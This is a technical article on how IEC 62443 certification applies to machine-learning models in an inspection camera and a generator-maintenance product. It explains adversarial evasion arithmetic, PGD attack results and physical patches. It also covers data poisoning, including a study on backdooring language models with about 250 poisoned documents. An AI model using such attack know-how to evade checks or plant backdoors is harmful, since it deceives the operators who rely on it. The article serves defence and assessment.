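IEC 62443-4-2 applies to individual products, so a camera can meet or fail it. Most of its component requirements (CRs), such as those on passwords and session locks, apply in the same way whether or not the camera contains a neural network. Eight bear directly on the neural network, and five of these help protect or identify the file that contains it. The other three concern inputs, outputs and errors, and offer little protection against someone who shows the camera a carefully altered bottle.

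### An illustrative camera

The camera above the bottling plant's filling line is hypothetical, but real inspection stations have similar parts. *An Integrated and Robust Vision System* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a research rig that inspects screw threads. LEDs light the part, and a stepper motor moves it past the cameras. A small computer coordinates the motion and the image capture, and sends the images to a separate host computer, which runs the neural network.

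Part 4-2 has four categories of component: software applications, embedded devices, host devices and network devices. The bottling camera runs its neural network on a built-in processor, so it is an embedded device, and its category-specific requirements have the prefix EDR. In the thread rig, the neural network is a software application on a host device, and pictures reach it over a cable. Anyone who can alter the traffic on that cable can change a picture without touching the part being inspected. CR 3.1 covers such links, and from SL 2 the receiving component must also verify that the data are authentic.

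A public assessment shows what satisfies these requirements for ordinary firmware. The certification company Bureau Veritas assessed the Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source Linux base for industrial devices, against Part 4-2. *CIP IEC-62443-4-2 Foundational Requirement-3 Assessment details* (Kumar, Nieddu and Balakumar, 2025) lists the evidence for the system integrity requirements. The entries for CR 4.1 and CR 7.8 below describe common practice instead.

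| Requirement | What it asks of the component | What satisfies it for ordinary firmware |
|---|---|---|
| CR 3.4, software and information integrity | Check software, configuration and other data for changes, and report the results | A tool that detects changes to critical files |
| CR 3.5, input validation | Check inputs that control the process or arrive through external interfaces | Bureau Veritas sent malformed network messages, and CIP passed the test |
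| CR 3.6, deterministic output | Put outputs into a preset state when normal operation fails | CIP leaves this to the product maker, who programs the fallback |
| CR 3.7, error handling | Handle errors without giving attackers useful information | After a deliberately wrong login, the logs reveal nothing useful |
| CR 4.1, information confidentiality | Protect restricted information in storage and in transit | Encrypted storage and connections |
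| CR 7.8, component inventory | Support the plant's inventory of components | The device reports its type and firmware version |
| EDR 3.10, support for updates | Accept updates and, from SL 2, verify them before installation | Signed updates; a corrupted test file fails the check |
| EDR 3.14, integrity of the boot process | Verify the firmware, software and settings needed to start and run | The device refuses to start if the firmware has an unauthorised signature |

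### Protecting the model as a file

The checks for CR 3.4 work as well on a neural network as on any other file. If someone replaces the network with one that accepts chipped bottles, the tool reports that the file has changed. But the tool checks only the files on its list, which Kumar and colleagues leave to the product maker. The list should cover the reject threshold, which may be in an ordinary settings file, as well as the network's weights. An attacker who raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 disables the camera almost as thoroughly as one who replaces the weights.

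EDR 3.14, the secure boot requirement, raises a similar problem of scope. It covers the software and configuration data the device needs to start and run, which arguably includes the neural network. CIP's evidence covered the bootloader and an image containing the operating system's kernel and start-up files. If the camera maker keeps the neural network on a separate data partition, the camera may load it after the secure boot checks have finished, in which case the maker would have to add another check.

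Signed updates protect the neural network if it arrives inside the signed package, but a network retrained on site lacks the camera maker's signature. EDR 3.13, which applies from SL 2, requires the device to let asset owners install their own trusted keys. This is meant to let owners authorise programs that they add to a device, and a retrained network fits that description reasonably well. The bottler could therefore sign each new version with its own key and set the camera to refuse any other.

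None of these checks detects poisoning, because the supplier or the bottler signs a poisoned network like any other version.

CR 4.1 applies to information that only authorised users may read, so the supplier first has to treat the neural network as restricted. Encryption then stops a thief from copying the weights out of a stolen camera. CIP, for example, encrypts its data partitions and protects the key with a security chip. CR 4.2, which again applies from SL 2, requires the device to be able to erase restricted information when the plant retires it. Neither requirement prevents model theft by imitation, because the thief only needs to buy the same camera.

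CR 7.8 helps the least of the five requirements. The camera can meet it by reporting only its type and firmware version, which would not show in the inventory that the camera contains a neural network. CR 7.8 does not require the camera to report the network's version or a fingerprint of its file, though a supplier could easily add both.

### Preset outputs and error messages

CR 3.6, deterministic output, concerns what happens to the outputs when the component can no longer operate normally, for example during an attack. Despite its title, it does not require a neural network to always give the same answer to the same picture. The user may be able to choose between switching an output off, holding its last good value, setting a fixed value or calculating one from the current state. The choice is difficult for the air jet, because switching it off lets every chipped bottle through and firing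 it continuously rejects every bottle. Stopping the belt may be the best option, but that also requires the belt's controller to act.

The fallback also depends on the camera detecting that something is wrong, but a fooled network returns its answer at the usual speed and raises no error. Fu and colleagues propose monitoring the results as well, so that a sudden change in the number of detected defects, or an unusual cluster of defect types, can trigger an alarm or pause the system.

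The bottler could do the same. About 18 chipped bottles reach the camera every hour. If chips occur independently and the camera catches them all, the probability of an hour without rejects is e^(−18), or about one in 66 million, so such an hour should trigger an alarm. Ten minutes without a reject would happen about 5% of the time, so a much faster alarm would produce too many false alarms. An attacker who gets three chipped bottles an hour past the camera lowers the average number of rejects only from 18 to 15 an hour, which is within normal variation.

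Part 4-2 requires continuous monitoring in CR 6.2, but this requirement is usually interpreted narrowly. CIP met it with the file-checking tool used for CR 3.4, which would not detect a change in the reject rate.

CR 3.7 concerns error messages that help an attacker, such as a login screen that reveals whether the name or the password was wrong. The network's scores are not error messages, so CR 3.7 does not cover them, but they can help an attacker in a similar way. A camera that displays "chipped, 0.53" shows an attacker how close an altered bottle came to passing. Technicians need the scores to investigate faults, so a sensible compromise is to keep them in a log that only authorised staff can read and to send only the verdict to the line.

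### Why a valid image can fool the camera

The main gap is in CR 3.5, because evasion needs no malformed data. MITRE ATT&CK's *Validate Program Inputs* (2023) links CR 3.5 to checks on the format and content of inputs, which should keep values within their intended operating ranges. For a picture, that could mean checking the dimensions, the number of colour channels and whether brightness values are within the permitted scale. The test for CIP had even less to do with the neural network, since it used malformed messages in basic network protocols.

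A simplified camera shows why. Suppose it calculates a defect score directly from the pixels:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the brightness of the first pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, w₁ is its learned weight, and b is a constant. The camera rejects a bottle if the score is positive. An attacker may change each pixel by at most e. Darkening a pixel with a positive weight by e lowers the score by e times the weight, and so does brightening a pixel with a negative weight, if the minus sign is ignored. If the attacker picks the harmful direction for every pixel, the total drop is:

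largest drop = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A 100 by 100 picture has 10,000 pixels. If the mean absolute weight is 0.005, the absolute weights add up to 50. With e = 0.01, the largest drop in the score is 0.5. That drop takes a chipped bottle's score from +0.4 to −0.1, so the camera accepts it.

No pixel has changed by more than 1% of the brightness scale, or about two and a half steps out of 255 in an ordinary digital picture. (Pixels that are already fully black or white can change in only one direction, so the real drop may be slightly smaller.) The picture has the same dimensions, and its values are still in range. A range check strict enough to catch a 1% change would also reject good pictures whenever the lamp aged or the glass varied a little.

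Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.005 and each of the 10,000 pixels moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the standard deviation of the change in score is 0.01 × 0.005 × √10,000 = 0.005. The deliberate attack changes the score by 100 times that amount. A supplier can therefore test a camera thoroughly with noisy pictures and learn almost nothing about its resistance to evasion.

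A small, visible mark can work by the same arithmetic. An attacker who changes only 200 pixels by 0.5 each also gets a drop of 0.5 × 200 × 0.005 = 0.5. Those pixels cover 2% of the picture, roughly a square of 14 by 14. A person might notice the mark, but every pixel value is still valid.

A neural network is nonlinear, but close to a given picture it often behaves approximately linearly, and its slope with respect to each pixel takes the place of the weight. A common research method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the picture by a small step in the harmful direction, recalculates the slopes and repeats, staying within the limit e.

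### Experiments on industrial inspection

Two recent studies used PGD to attack models that detect defects in photographs of industrial products. Both tested on MVTec AD, a public image collection, with a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, which is three times the limit in the example above. They report AUROC, the probability, here in per cent, that the model gives a random faulty item a higher defect score than a random sound one. A perfect model scores 100, random guessing scores 50, and a model that scores near 0 ranks almost every pair the wrong way round.

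The first study, *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025), attacked ten existing detectors with 1,000 steps of PGD. The score of the widely used PatchCore on MVTec AD fell from 99.1 to 3.9, and none of the ten stayed above 13.7. The study then tried the standard defence, adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked pictures as well as unaltered ones. This raised PatchCore's score under attack only to 14.3. The paper attributes the poor result to a lack of faulty examples, since such detectors usually learn only from photographs of sound items.

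PatchGuard, the paper's own detector, learns from artificial defects. A program finds a region that probably belongs to the object and distorts it, so the defect's exact location is known. The model then trains on the normal and distorted pictures and on attacked versions of both. It scored 71.1 under attack, but only 88.1 on clean pictures, 11 points below PatchCore.

The second study concerns detectors that need very few photographs, which would suit a small bottler. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) gave a large pretrained vision model between one and eight pictures of defect-free items. The detector divides each new picture into patches, compares each patch with its nearest match in the stored pictures and treats a large difference as a likely defect. This comparison gives an attacker no reliable gradient to follow,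 so Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to imitate it and used that network's gradients to attack the detector. With four stored pictures, 20 steps of PGD reduced the score from 97.5 to 25.8.

Their defence has two parts. One scores eight slightly shifted versions of each picture and takes the median score, because the attack depends on how the vision model's grid of patches lines up with the picture. The other is a small network meant to remove the effect of the attack from the model's internal features.

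| Detector on MVTec AD | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 3.9 |
| PatchCore with adversarial training | 92.3 | 14.3 |
| PatchGuard | 88.1 | 71.1 |
| Four-picture detector | 97.5 | 25.8 |
| Four-picture detector with the defence | 97.7 | 76.2 |
| The same, when the attacker allows for the defence | 97.7 | 67.1 |

The last row is the most relevant to a buyer, since an attacker who owns the product can study its defences too. On MPDD, a harder collection, the figure was 55.4, barely better than chance. These defences are a real improvement, but a camera that performed this badly in ordinary production would be useless to the bottler. The shifted pictures also require more computation. On a line that fills ten bottles a second, the camera would need to process 80 pictures a second, and Khan and Krawczyk ran their experiments on a workstation graphics card,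 not a camera's processor.

The experiments may overstate the danger to a working line. In them, the attacker knows the model and can change every pixel directly. The attack also raises the scores of sound items while lowering those of faulty ones, whereas a saboteur who only wants chipped bottles to pass would leave the sound ones alone. The bottling camera runs its neural network on the device, so anyone who could change the pixels before they reach the network would already control the camera and could make it accept everything. The digital results apply more directly to designs like the thread rig, if the link to the host is unprotected.

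Checking the form of a picture does help against some attacks. *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies changes to the transparency layer that some image files have in addition to their three colour layers. Software may ignore this layer while a screen uses it, so a model can process a different image from the one a person sees. In one illustration, the model reads a C and the viewer sees an H. The paper's detector, which examines the transparency values, separated attacked files from normal ones with an AUROC of 99.8. A component could also refuse any picture with a fourth layer, which is the kind of check that CR 3.5 calls for. The bottling camera's sensor doesn't produce a transparency layer, so this attack is more of a concern when staff import photographs for retraining.

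### Locked doors, fixed lighting and a second sensor

A plant engineer might object that none of this matters on a guarded production line, because the attacker would have to alter real bottles, under the plant's lamps, and get them past every other check.

Physical attacks are possible but harder than digital ones. *AdvScene* (2026), a paper on evaluating physical attacks, reports that early work showed altered pictures can survive printing and recapture by a camera, and that later researchers attacked the recognition of traffic signs and people. It also describes the evaluation of physical attacks as limited. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), models that locate objects are harder to attack than models that only classify them, and printed patches are difficult to keep effective in real conditions. Khan and Krawczyk leave physical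 attacks on industrial inspection to future work. The bottler therefore has good evidence that the models are fragile, but much weaker evidence that anyone could exploit this on a filling line.

Physical access control helps. From SL 2, EDR 3.11 requires an embedded device to resist or reveal tampering, for example with seals or special screws. This protects the camera's housing, but the bottles it inspects come from outside the plant. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) points out that an attacker who uses a printed patch doesn't need direct access to the deployed model during the attack. If the glass supplier pays a penalty for each rejected bottle, it has a motive to defeat the camera, and its staff handle every bottle before it reaches the plant. The same conflict of interest can arise wherever a factory uses a camera to inspect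 parts it buys.

An enclosure and fixed lighting should make some physical attacks harder and others easier. Some attacks use lasers, projectors or other light instead of a printed mark, and an enclosure around the camera should block most of them. But a mark on an object normally has to work despite changes in lighting, pose and distance, which is why physical attacks tend to be conspicuous, according to *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025). An inspection station keeps the lighting and distance nearly constant so that its model works well, which also makes the attacker's task easier. Bottles turn on the belt, however, so a mark on one side will often face away from the camera.

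The second sensor is probably the best of these protections, if it measures something the camera does not. Suppose the camera passes 90% of chipped bottles that carry the mark, and a pressure test, which the mark cannot affect, misses 5% of chipped bottles. If the errors are independent, only 4.5% of the marked chipped bottles pass both. A second camera with the same neural network would add very little, because a mark that gets a chipped bottle past one camera is likely to get it past the other.

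The objection is therefore fairly strong for the bottling line, but weaker where the attacker makes the inspected object. In both cases, most of the protection comes from the station and the plant around the camera. Part 4-2 allows such compensating countermeasures, but a buyer cannot infer from the camera's certificate that a particular line has them.

### What a component certificate attests

In *Qualitative Analysis for Validating IEC 62443-4-2 Requirements in DevSecOps* (2023), Göttel, Kabir-Querrec and colleagues at the industrial equipment maker ABB describe how ISASecure certifies components. The supplier's development process must first meet Part 4-1. The certifier then examines the documents from the product's development and goes through each requirement of Part 4-2. For each one, ISASecure specifies a validation activity, which may or may not include an independent test. A scanner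 also checks the product for vulnerabilities listed in a public database.

Suppliers of embedded devices must also test for themselves how the devices handle malformed or excessive network traffic, because the certifier does not run this test during the audit. None of the activities that Göttel and colleagues describe involves showing altered objects to a camera. A certificate therefore confirms that the product has certain security functions, that its maker follows a secure process and that the required scans and tests have found no unacceptable flaws. This is useful, but none of it measures how often the neural network is wrong under attack.

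A higher security level does not add one because, as Göttel and colleagues note, the levels are qualitative. The requirements relevant to the neural network change as follows.

| Requirement | At SL 1 | Added at SL 2 | Added at SL 3 | Added at SL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR 3.4, integrity | Integrity check | Authenticity check | Automatic notification | Nothing |
| CR 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 4.1 | The full requirement | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
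| CR 7.8, inventory | Not required | Inventory support | Nothing | Nothing |
| EDR 3.10, updates | Support for updates | Authenticity and integrity check | Nothing | Nothing |
| EDR 3.14, boot process | Integrity check | Authenticity check with the supplier's trusted key | Nothing | Nothing |

The input validation requirement is the same at all four security levels, so a camera certified to SL 4 may have no better defence against an altered bottle than one certified to SL 1. SL 4 does require stronger conventional protection, such as a second person's approval for critical actions.

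The step from SL 1 to SL 2 matters most for the model file. *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024), a paper for buyers and suppliers by ISCI, the institute behind ISASecure, recommends SL 2 because the capabilities at SL 1 don't address intentional attacks. The advice is for components in general, but it suits a camera with a neural network especially well because, at SL 1, the camera need not verify that an update is genuine. An attacker might therefore install a different network through the normal update function.

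Evaluators could consider evasion without a new CR. The method in IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), a technical specification for evaluating components against Part 4-2, starts from a documented security context and threat model. An evaluator can ask what the camera maker did about altered bottles if the threat model includes them, but a camera whose threat model covers only network attacks can pass without anyone raising evasion. A buyer who cares about evasion should ask to see the threat model as well as the certificate.

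## A predictive-maintenance model under IEC 62443-4-1

IEC 62443-4-1 covers a product maker's development process, so it is the relevant part when an evaluator asks what a camera maker did about altered bottles. Vardhan and colleagues describe Parts 4-1 and 4-2 as the main way for device makers to demonstrate compliance to industrial customers. Part 4-1 is potentially more useful for a learned model, because data and training determine most of the model's behaviour before there is a finished product to examine. But the committee wrote it with code in mind, and several requirements fit data and weights only if the supplier interprets them broadly.

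### A model for 400 generators

Suppose the supplier of the bottling plant's maintenance program also sells a version for standby diesel generators. A small box on each generator records vibration, temperature, oil pressure and load, and sends the readings to the supplier's cloud account. When a generator breaks down, a technician at the site records the date and cause.

The supplier has three years of readings from 400 generators at 200 sites, or 438,000 generator-days. It labels a day positive if the generator failed within the next 30 days. There were 60 failures, so about 1,800 generator-days, or 0.4% of the total, are positive. The supplier takes a general model of machine vibration that another company published and trains it further on the generator data.

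Part 4-1 has 47 requirements grouped into eight practices. The middle column below follows the requirement titles in IEC's 2018 edition and the short descriptions in *Integration of Security Standards in DevOps Pipelines* (2021). The right-hand column is an interpretation of the requirements for the generator model.

| Practice | For code | For data, training and weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security management (SM-1 to SM-13) | A defined process, competent staff, a secure development environment, control of outside components | The process covers data collection; the training servers count as a development environment; a named person answers for the labels |
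| 2. Specification of security requirements (SR-1 to SR-5) | A security context, a threat model and reviewed requirements | The threat model starts at the customers' sensors; requirements limit missed failures under a stated attack |
| 3. Secure by design (SD-1 to SD-4) | Several layers of defence and design reviews | Fixed oil-pressure and temperature alarms that work without the model |
| 4. Secure implementation (SI-1, SI-2) | Coding standards and reviews | Reviewed labelling and training scripts; recorded settings; model files in a format that cannot run code when loaded |
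| 5. Verification and validation testing (SVV-1 to SVV-5) | Tests of requirements, threat mitigations and vulnerabilities; penetration tests | Tests with altered readings and labels, on failures that the training team has never seen |
| 6. Management of security-related issues (DM-1 to DM-6) | Receive, assess, address and disclose problems | The same, with a measure of what retraining did not fix |
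| 7. Security update management (SUM-1 to SUM-5) | Qualify, document and deliver updates on time | Qualify new weights for each kind of site |
| 8. Security guidelines (SG-1 to SG-7) | Instructions for hardening, operation, accounts and disposal | The engines and loads the model covers; what happens to a customer's readings at the end |

Part 4-1's emphasis on code goes back to its sources. IEC says the standard came largely from ISCI's certification requirements, which drew on sources such as the Common Criteria for evaluating IT products and a standard for aircraft software. SM-1, as *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026) restates it, requires a process consistent with commonly accepted product development processes. Software engineers broadly agree on what those are, but there is less agreement for model training. *MLSMM* (2023), which proposes a way to grade security practices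 across the machine-learning lifecycle, observes that this kind of assessment has received less attention than its counterpart for traditional software.

Readers can find similar requirements, without buying the standard, in NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*. Lembree and Staggs write that Part 4-1 satisfies all of the framework's requirements. In 2024, NIST supplemented the framework with SP 800-218A, which covers generative AI and large general-purpose models and adds a practice for checking training data for signs of poisoning. Part 4-1 has no requirement with a comparable title.

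### Customers' readings as an unvetted input

SM-9 requires a supplier to manage the security risks of components that others provide. IEC defines a component as one of the parts that make up a product or system, which may be hardware or software. The generator readings come from 200 outside organisations, and the labels come from technicians the supplier has never met, but the readings stay on the supplier's servers and do not ship with the product. Taken literally, SM-9 covers the open-source library that parses the readings but not the readings themselves.

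A draft European amendment does not obviously close this gap. iTeh Standards' *EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/prAA:2026* (2026) contains the draft, which CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, circulated in March 2026 with comments due by 5 June. It defines a third-party component as one "included in a product" and developed and maintained by a third-party supplier, a definition that again excludes training data.

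The customers also have reasons to mislabel failures. A site manager who neglected the oil changes may record a breakdown as a planned replacement, without intending an attack. If this happens to six of the 60 failures, it changes the labels on 180 of 438,000 generator-days, or 0.04% of the data, but removes 10% of the positive examples. If those six were the only coolant-pump failures in the collection, the model learns to classify a failing coolant pump as normal.

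A supplier who wanted to apply SM-9 in spirit could do the following:

1. Hold new data apart from the training set until someone has checked their source, format and physical plausibility.
2. Compare the labels with independent evidence, such as orders for spare parts.
3. Train one model on everything and another without a given customer, then compare the two on failures that the supplier's own engineers have confirmed.
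4. Investigate any customer whose removal changes the results a lot.

With 200 customers, step 3 takes 200 extra training runs, which is feasible for a small model of sensor readings but not for a large language model. The step also misses cases where several customers make the same false entry, because removing any one of them changes little.

### How much poison is enough

The best-known recent measurement of poisoning comes from language models. Many earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the training data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments), and mixed in a fixed number of poisoned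 documents. In the main experiment, the poison taught the model to produce meaningless text whenever a particular phrase appeared.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not reliably enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were roughly 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues also varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and the order in which the poisoned data appeared in training. They found the same dynamics in fine-tuning, where a developer continues to train an existing model. The generator supplier does something similar with the published vibration model.

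The number 250 does not apply to generators. A language model learns from text that strangers can put on the web, whereas a false generator reading has to come through a customer's site, the network or the supplier's database. The models also differ in size and design, and the training examples are generator-days rather than documents. The trigger is different too. A rare phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so clean documents probably do little to counteract the poisoned ones. Vibration readings are continuous and noisy, and some ordinary ones may resemble the attacker's pattern closely enough to weaken its effect. However, an attacker who can alter unauthenticated network traffic could choose a pattern that no healthy or failing engine produces.

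The study still seems to give a good reason to distrust percentages. A supplier who tells a customer "we have so much data that one bad site cannot matter" is relying on the assumption that failed for language models. The assumption is even weaker for rare failures, as the six mislabelled breakdowns illustrate. The supplier should set its limits on the number of confirmed examples of each type of failure, and on how many come from one source.

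### The pretrained model and its bill of materials

The published vibration model fits SM-9 better because its weights, after further training, are in the product. A table by the software company Wind River (2023) links SM-9 and SM-10 to an example from NIST's framework in which the buyer requires provenance data and a way to verify integrity for every component. For a code library, that usually means a known origin and a signature. The supplier can check the weights file in the same way, but a valid signature does not rule out poisoning, as with the camera.

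ISAGCA's *AI and Machine Learning in Automation* recommends security audits of pretrained models before integration, but doesn't specify what an auditor would look for. An auditor can't read a model's weights the way they would read code, but they can test the model on chosen inputs, ask for records of its training, and compare it with a second model from another source. A model with a backdoor could still pass all three checks if the auditor doesn't know the trigger.

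In the 2018 edition, SM-10 covers components that a third party develops specially for the supplier. The draft amendment deletes that requirement and includes such components in its definition of third-party components. A model that a contractor fine-tunes for the supplier would then fall under the revised SM-9. It is unclear whether the words "developed and maintained" cover the many published models that nobody maintains any more.

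A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a structured list of what a piece of software contains. The draft's definition includes name, version, origin, licence, copyright and known vulnerabilities. Two common formats already have optional fields for AI. CycloneDX has supported machine-learning models as components since version 1.5 (2023), and SPDX 3.0 (2024) has separate profiles for AI models and datasets.

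| Entry | What it could reveal about the generator product | What it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | The library that runs the model, its version and its known flaws | That the model exists, if it ships as an unlabelled data file |
| Model | The published model underneath, its type, its reported accuracy and its limitations | A backdoor, or accuracy on the bottler's own generator |
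| Dataset | Where the readings came from, their number, the sensors and the processing | The six false labels |

The entries are only as reliable as the supplier's records, and a full dataset entry could expose other customers' names. They are most useful when a problem is discovered later. If the publisher of the vibration model announces that someone tampered with it, a supplier with model entries can find every affected product the same day, instead of relying on its engineers to remember which products started from that model.

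Automated scans of the product are no substitute, because the required checks would not expose a model that has learned to ignore coolant pumps. According to Black Duck's *Software testing included in final ISA/IEC 62443-4-1*, the composition analysis in SVV-3 must at least look for known vulnerabilities in components, links to vulnerable libraries, violations of security rules and risky compiler settings.

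### A threat model that begins at the sensor

SR-2 requires a threat model. *Using Process Models to understand Security Standards* (2021) shows Part 4-1 as a flow chart in which the threat model and the security requirements lead into the design work. Anything left out of the threat model is therefore likely to be missing from the design and the tests too.

IEC defines the attack surface as the physical and functional interfaces of a system that someone can access and so might exploit. For the generator product, a developer would list the box's network port, its USB socket, the update function and the cloud login. This list is suitable for code, but it covers only the delivered software and so omits the maintenance form through which the six false labels entered two years before delivery.

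Under a December 2020 revision, listed in the ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Baseline document versions and errata for SDLA 3.0.0 Specifications* (2025), ISCI's certification assessors consider accessible points of entry in the threat model. The supplier still decides where the system begins. A better diagram would follow the data from the sensor to the box, the cloud store, the label, the training run, the weights and the warning on a technician's screen. It would mark a trust boundary wherever the data pass from one organisation to another. The published vibration model would enter at the training run and cross a separate trust boundary there.

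The design practice calls for defence in depth, which in IEC's sense means that each layer should be autonomous and should not fail in the same ways as the others. A second model trained on the same false labels therefore does not count as a second layer, but a fixed alarm for low oil pressure does, provided that it reads its own sensor.

### Tests without a pass mark

SVV-3 covers vulnerability tests, such as sending malformed data to the product, and SVV-4 covers penetration tests, in which testers try to find and exploit weaknesses. *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (Longueira-Romero, Iglesias and colleagues, 2021) points out that Part 4-1 does not propose a technique for analysing vulnerabilities, indicate how to interpret the results, or define metrics or reference values.

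For code, certification schemes have filled part of this gap. ISASecure's *SSA-102 Baseline Errata* records a 2018 change to the pass criterion for vulnerability identification testing, which made it consistent with the scheme's version of DM-4. A scanner reports known flaws with severity scores, so a certifier can set a severity threshold for passing. A tester who finds that the model missed two failures after the temperature readings were altered has no such threshold to apply.

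The draft amendment could help because it introduces security test modules, each of which specifies an aim, a method and acceptance criteria, and groups them into four grades. That definition allows a module for model behaviour. In a module for the generators, a tester might change 10% of one customer's failure labels and retrain the model. The product would fail the test if the retrained model missed more than one additional failure in the confirmed test set.

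The supplier may have too few failures to test the model against a strict criterion. If it keeps 15 of its 60 failures for testing, a model that misses a fraction m of failures will still predict all 15 with probability (1 − m)¹⁵, assuming that the failures are independent. This probability is 5% when m is about 0.18, so a perfect score is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a model that misses almost one failure in five. Keeping more failures for testing leaves fewer for training.

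SVV-5 concerns the independence of testers from developers, and the same principle applies to machine learning. The people who train the model should not have access to the failure cases used for testing, because a team that checks its model against the same 15 cases every week will gradually fit the model to them.

### A defect that retraining only reduces

Suppose a customer reports that the model misses failures on generators running at low load. Under DM-1 to DM-3, the supplier receives, reviews and assesses the report. It first has to decide whether the problem is a security issue or just a weak model. A reasonable test is whether someone could cause the condition on purpose. An intruder who can change the load settings can keep a generator at low load, so by this test the problem is a security issue.

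DM-4 covers addressing the issue. There is no faulty line of code to correct, so the supplier collects more low-load data and retrains the model. The retrained model misses two of 20 recorded low-load failures, down from six. Part of that drop may be due to chance because there are so few cases.

The supplier could record the remaining miss rate as a known limitation, add a fixed vibration limit for low loads, and tell customers about both under DM-5, the disclosure requirement. The draft amendment would allow this, since under its general principles the supplier chooses a response based on how severe the issue is and how suitable the options are. Closing the report as fixed would be misleading, and leaving it open indefinitely would make the tracking system useless.

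The classification matters commercially because it could affect whether a product keeps its certificate. ISASecure's *CSA-102 Baseline Errata* has an entry on known, unfixed vulnerabilities under the maintenance of certificates. If remaining weaknesses in a model counted as such vulnerabilities, few products with learned models could keep a certificate for long, but if they never counted, suppliers would have little reason to look for them.

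### New weights as a security update

The retrained model now has to reach 200 sites. SUM-1 requires the supplier to qualify security updates, which for code means checking that the update fixes the problem and breaks nothing else. New weights may not count as a security update. The draft amendment defines security update management as acquiring, testing and installing software security updates, with "code changes" in brackets, and retraining a model may not change any code. A buyer can settle this by stating in the contract that any change to weights or thresholds counts as an update.

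Qualification at the supplier's office is not enough, because an average over all sites can hide a failure at a few. Suppose every site has the same number of generators, and a new model lowers the false-alarm rate from 2% of generator-days to 1.5%. The new rate could be 1% at 190 sites and 11% at the ten that burn a different fuel. Each generator at those ten sites would then get a false alarm about every nine days instead of every 50, and the technicians there would soon ignore the product.

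Each site could run the old and new models side by side for a month before switching. This would expose false alarms but provide almost no evidence about missed failures. With 60 failures in 1,200 generator-years, a given generator fails about once in 20 years, so its chance of failing during a 30-day trial is around 0.4%. The supplier therefore also needs to replay recorded failures from similar engines through the new model, but there may be no such recordings for a site with unusual engines.

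All this takes time, but SUM-5 requires timely delivery. For a flaw in the code, fast delivery usually takes priority. If the model only gives advice, a plant can fall back on scheduled inspections while it waits. ISAGCA recommends being able to return to an earlier version, which helps if the new weights perform poorly but not if the old ones are poisoned.

Other companies' updates can cause drift too. SUM-3 covers updates to dependent components, which are things outside the product that it relies on. If the maker of the generator's controller changes how it averages oil pressure, the readings shift and the predictions may get worse. Before issuing a compatibility notice for that update, the supplier should test the predictions as well as check that the box still connects.

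Part 4-1 applies to whoever develops and maintains the product, and explicitly not to its integrator or user. It therefore doesn't cover a bottler who retrains the model on its own generator. IEC hints at a remedy in a note that a service provider who supplies products for a plant takes on the role of product supplier. By analogy, whoever changes the weights should take on the supplier's duties for those weights.

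### Training and inference in the cloud

So far the box has run the model on site, but the supplier might prefer to run it in the cloud, where it already does the training. In December 2025, IEC published guidance for such arrangements in PAS 62443-1-6, which covers applying the series to the industrial internet of things. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a provisional document that IEC automatically withdraws after four years. This one makes recommendations to asset owners and refers to requirements elsewhere in the series. Much of its advice applies here, although none of its clause headings concerns machine learning.

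It adds the cloud service provider to the series' usual roles and distinguishes three kinds of service. With infrastructure as a service, the customer controls the operating system and applications on rented machines. With platform as a service, the customer controls only the applications. With software as a service, the customer uses the provider's application and can change at most a few settings. The generator supplier probably rents infrastructure or a platform from a cloud company and sells software as a service to the bottler. The bottler is then two contracts away from the computer that runs the model, although IEC still leaves the decision on acceptable risk to the asset owner.

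In this arrangement, the supplier can replace the model overnight without the bottler seeing an update. No file arrives at the site, so the signature check that Part 4-2 requires of an embedded device has nothing to check. The PAS says that the owner needs to authenticate the functionality of an external service as well as secure the connection to it. It also discusses "trustworthiness", which includes continually verifying that a service has the expected properties. For the generator model, the bottler could submit the same 20 recorded sequences every week, some of them from real failures, and compare the scores. A change in the scores means that the service has changed. This would catch an unannounced update, but not a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the 20 sequences.

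The amount of checking worth doing depends on how the output is used. In the PAS's example, an owner may demand more assurance from a cloud service that performs supervisory and control functions. Considerable doubt is acceptable in a warning that a technician reads on Monday morning. If the bottler lets the score start or stop the generator, the bottler should demand much more assurance, and the generator must keep working when the internet connection fails.

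Shared training creates a path between customers that is easy to overlook. The PAS advises owners to think of zones and conduits as virtual as well as physical. An intruder at the bottling plant may have no network route to a hospital that uses the same product, but false readings from the bottler's generator can still alter the model weights that the hospital receives next month. A drawing of network traffic at either site would not show this path. The supplier can reduce this risk by training a separate model for each customer, but with one failure per generator every 20 years, most customers would have too little data.

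### Retirement

The last practice covers the instructions that accompany the product, including those for secure disposal (SG-4). Disposing of the box securely means erasing its passwords, keys and stored readings. The bottler may also want the supplier to delete three years of operating data, which reveal when the plant runs and how hard.

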